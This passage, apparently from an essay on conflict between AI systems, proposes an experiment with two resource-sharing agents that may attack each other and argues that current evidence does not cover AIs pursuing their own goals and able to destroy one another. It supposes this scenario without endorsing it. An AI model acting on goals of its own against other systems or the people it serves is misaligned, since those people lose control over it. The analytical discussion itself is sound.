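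A direct test would give two agents a supply of two resources, let either attack the other, and vary how differently they valued the resources while holding their strength and the damage from fighting constant. If complementary demands make conflict less likely, attacks should become less common as the agents' preferences diverge. None of the experiments described here does this, and in all of them the agents' goals or values came from researchers, users or training rewards. States do pursue their own goals and can destroy one another, but we can learn little from their trade about how far those goals differ. Neither kind of evidence therefore covers the most important case, in which AIs pursue their own goals and can destroy one another.
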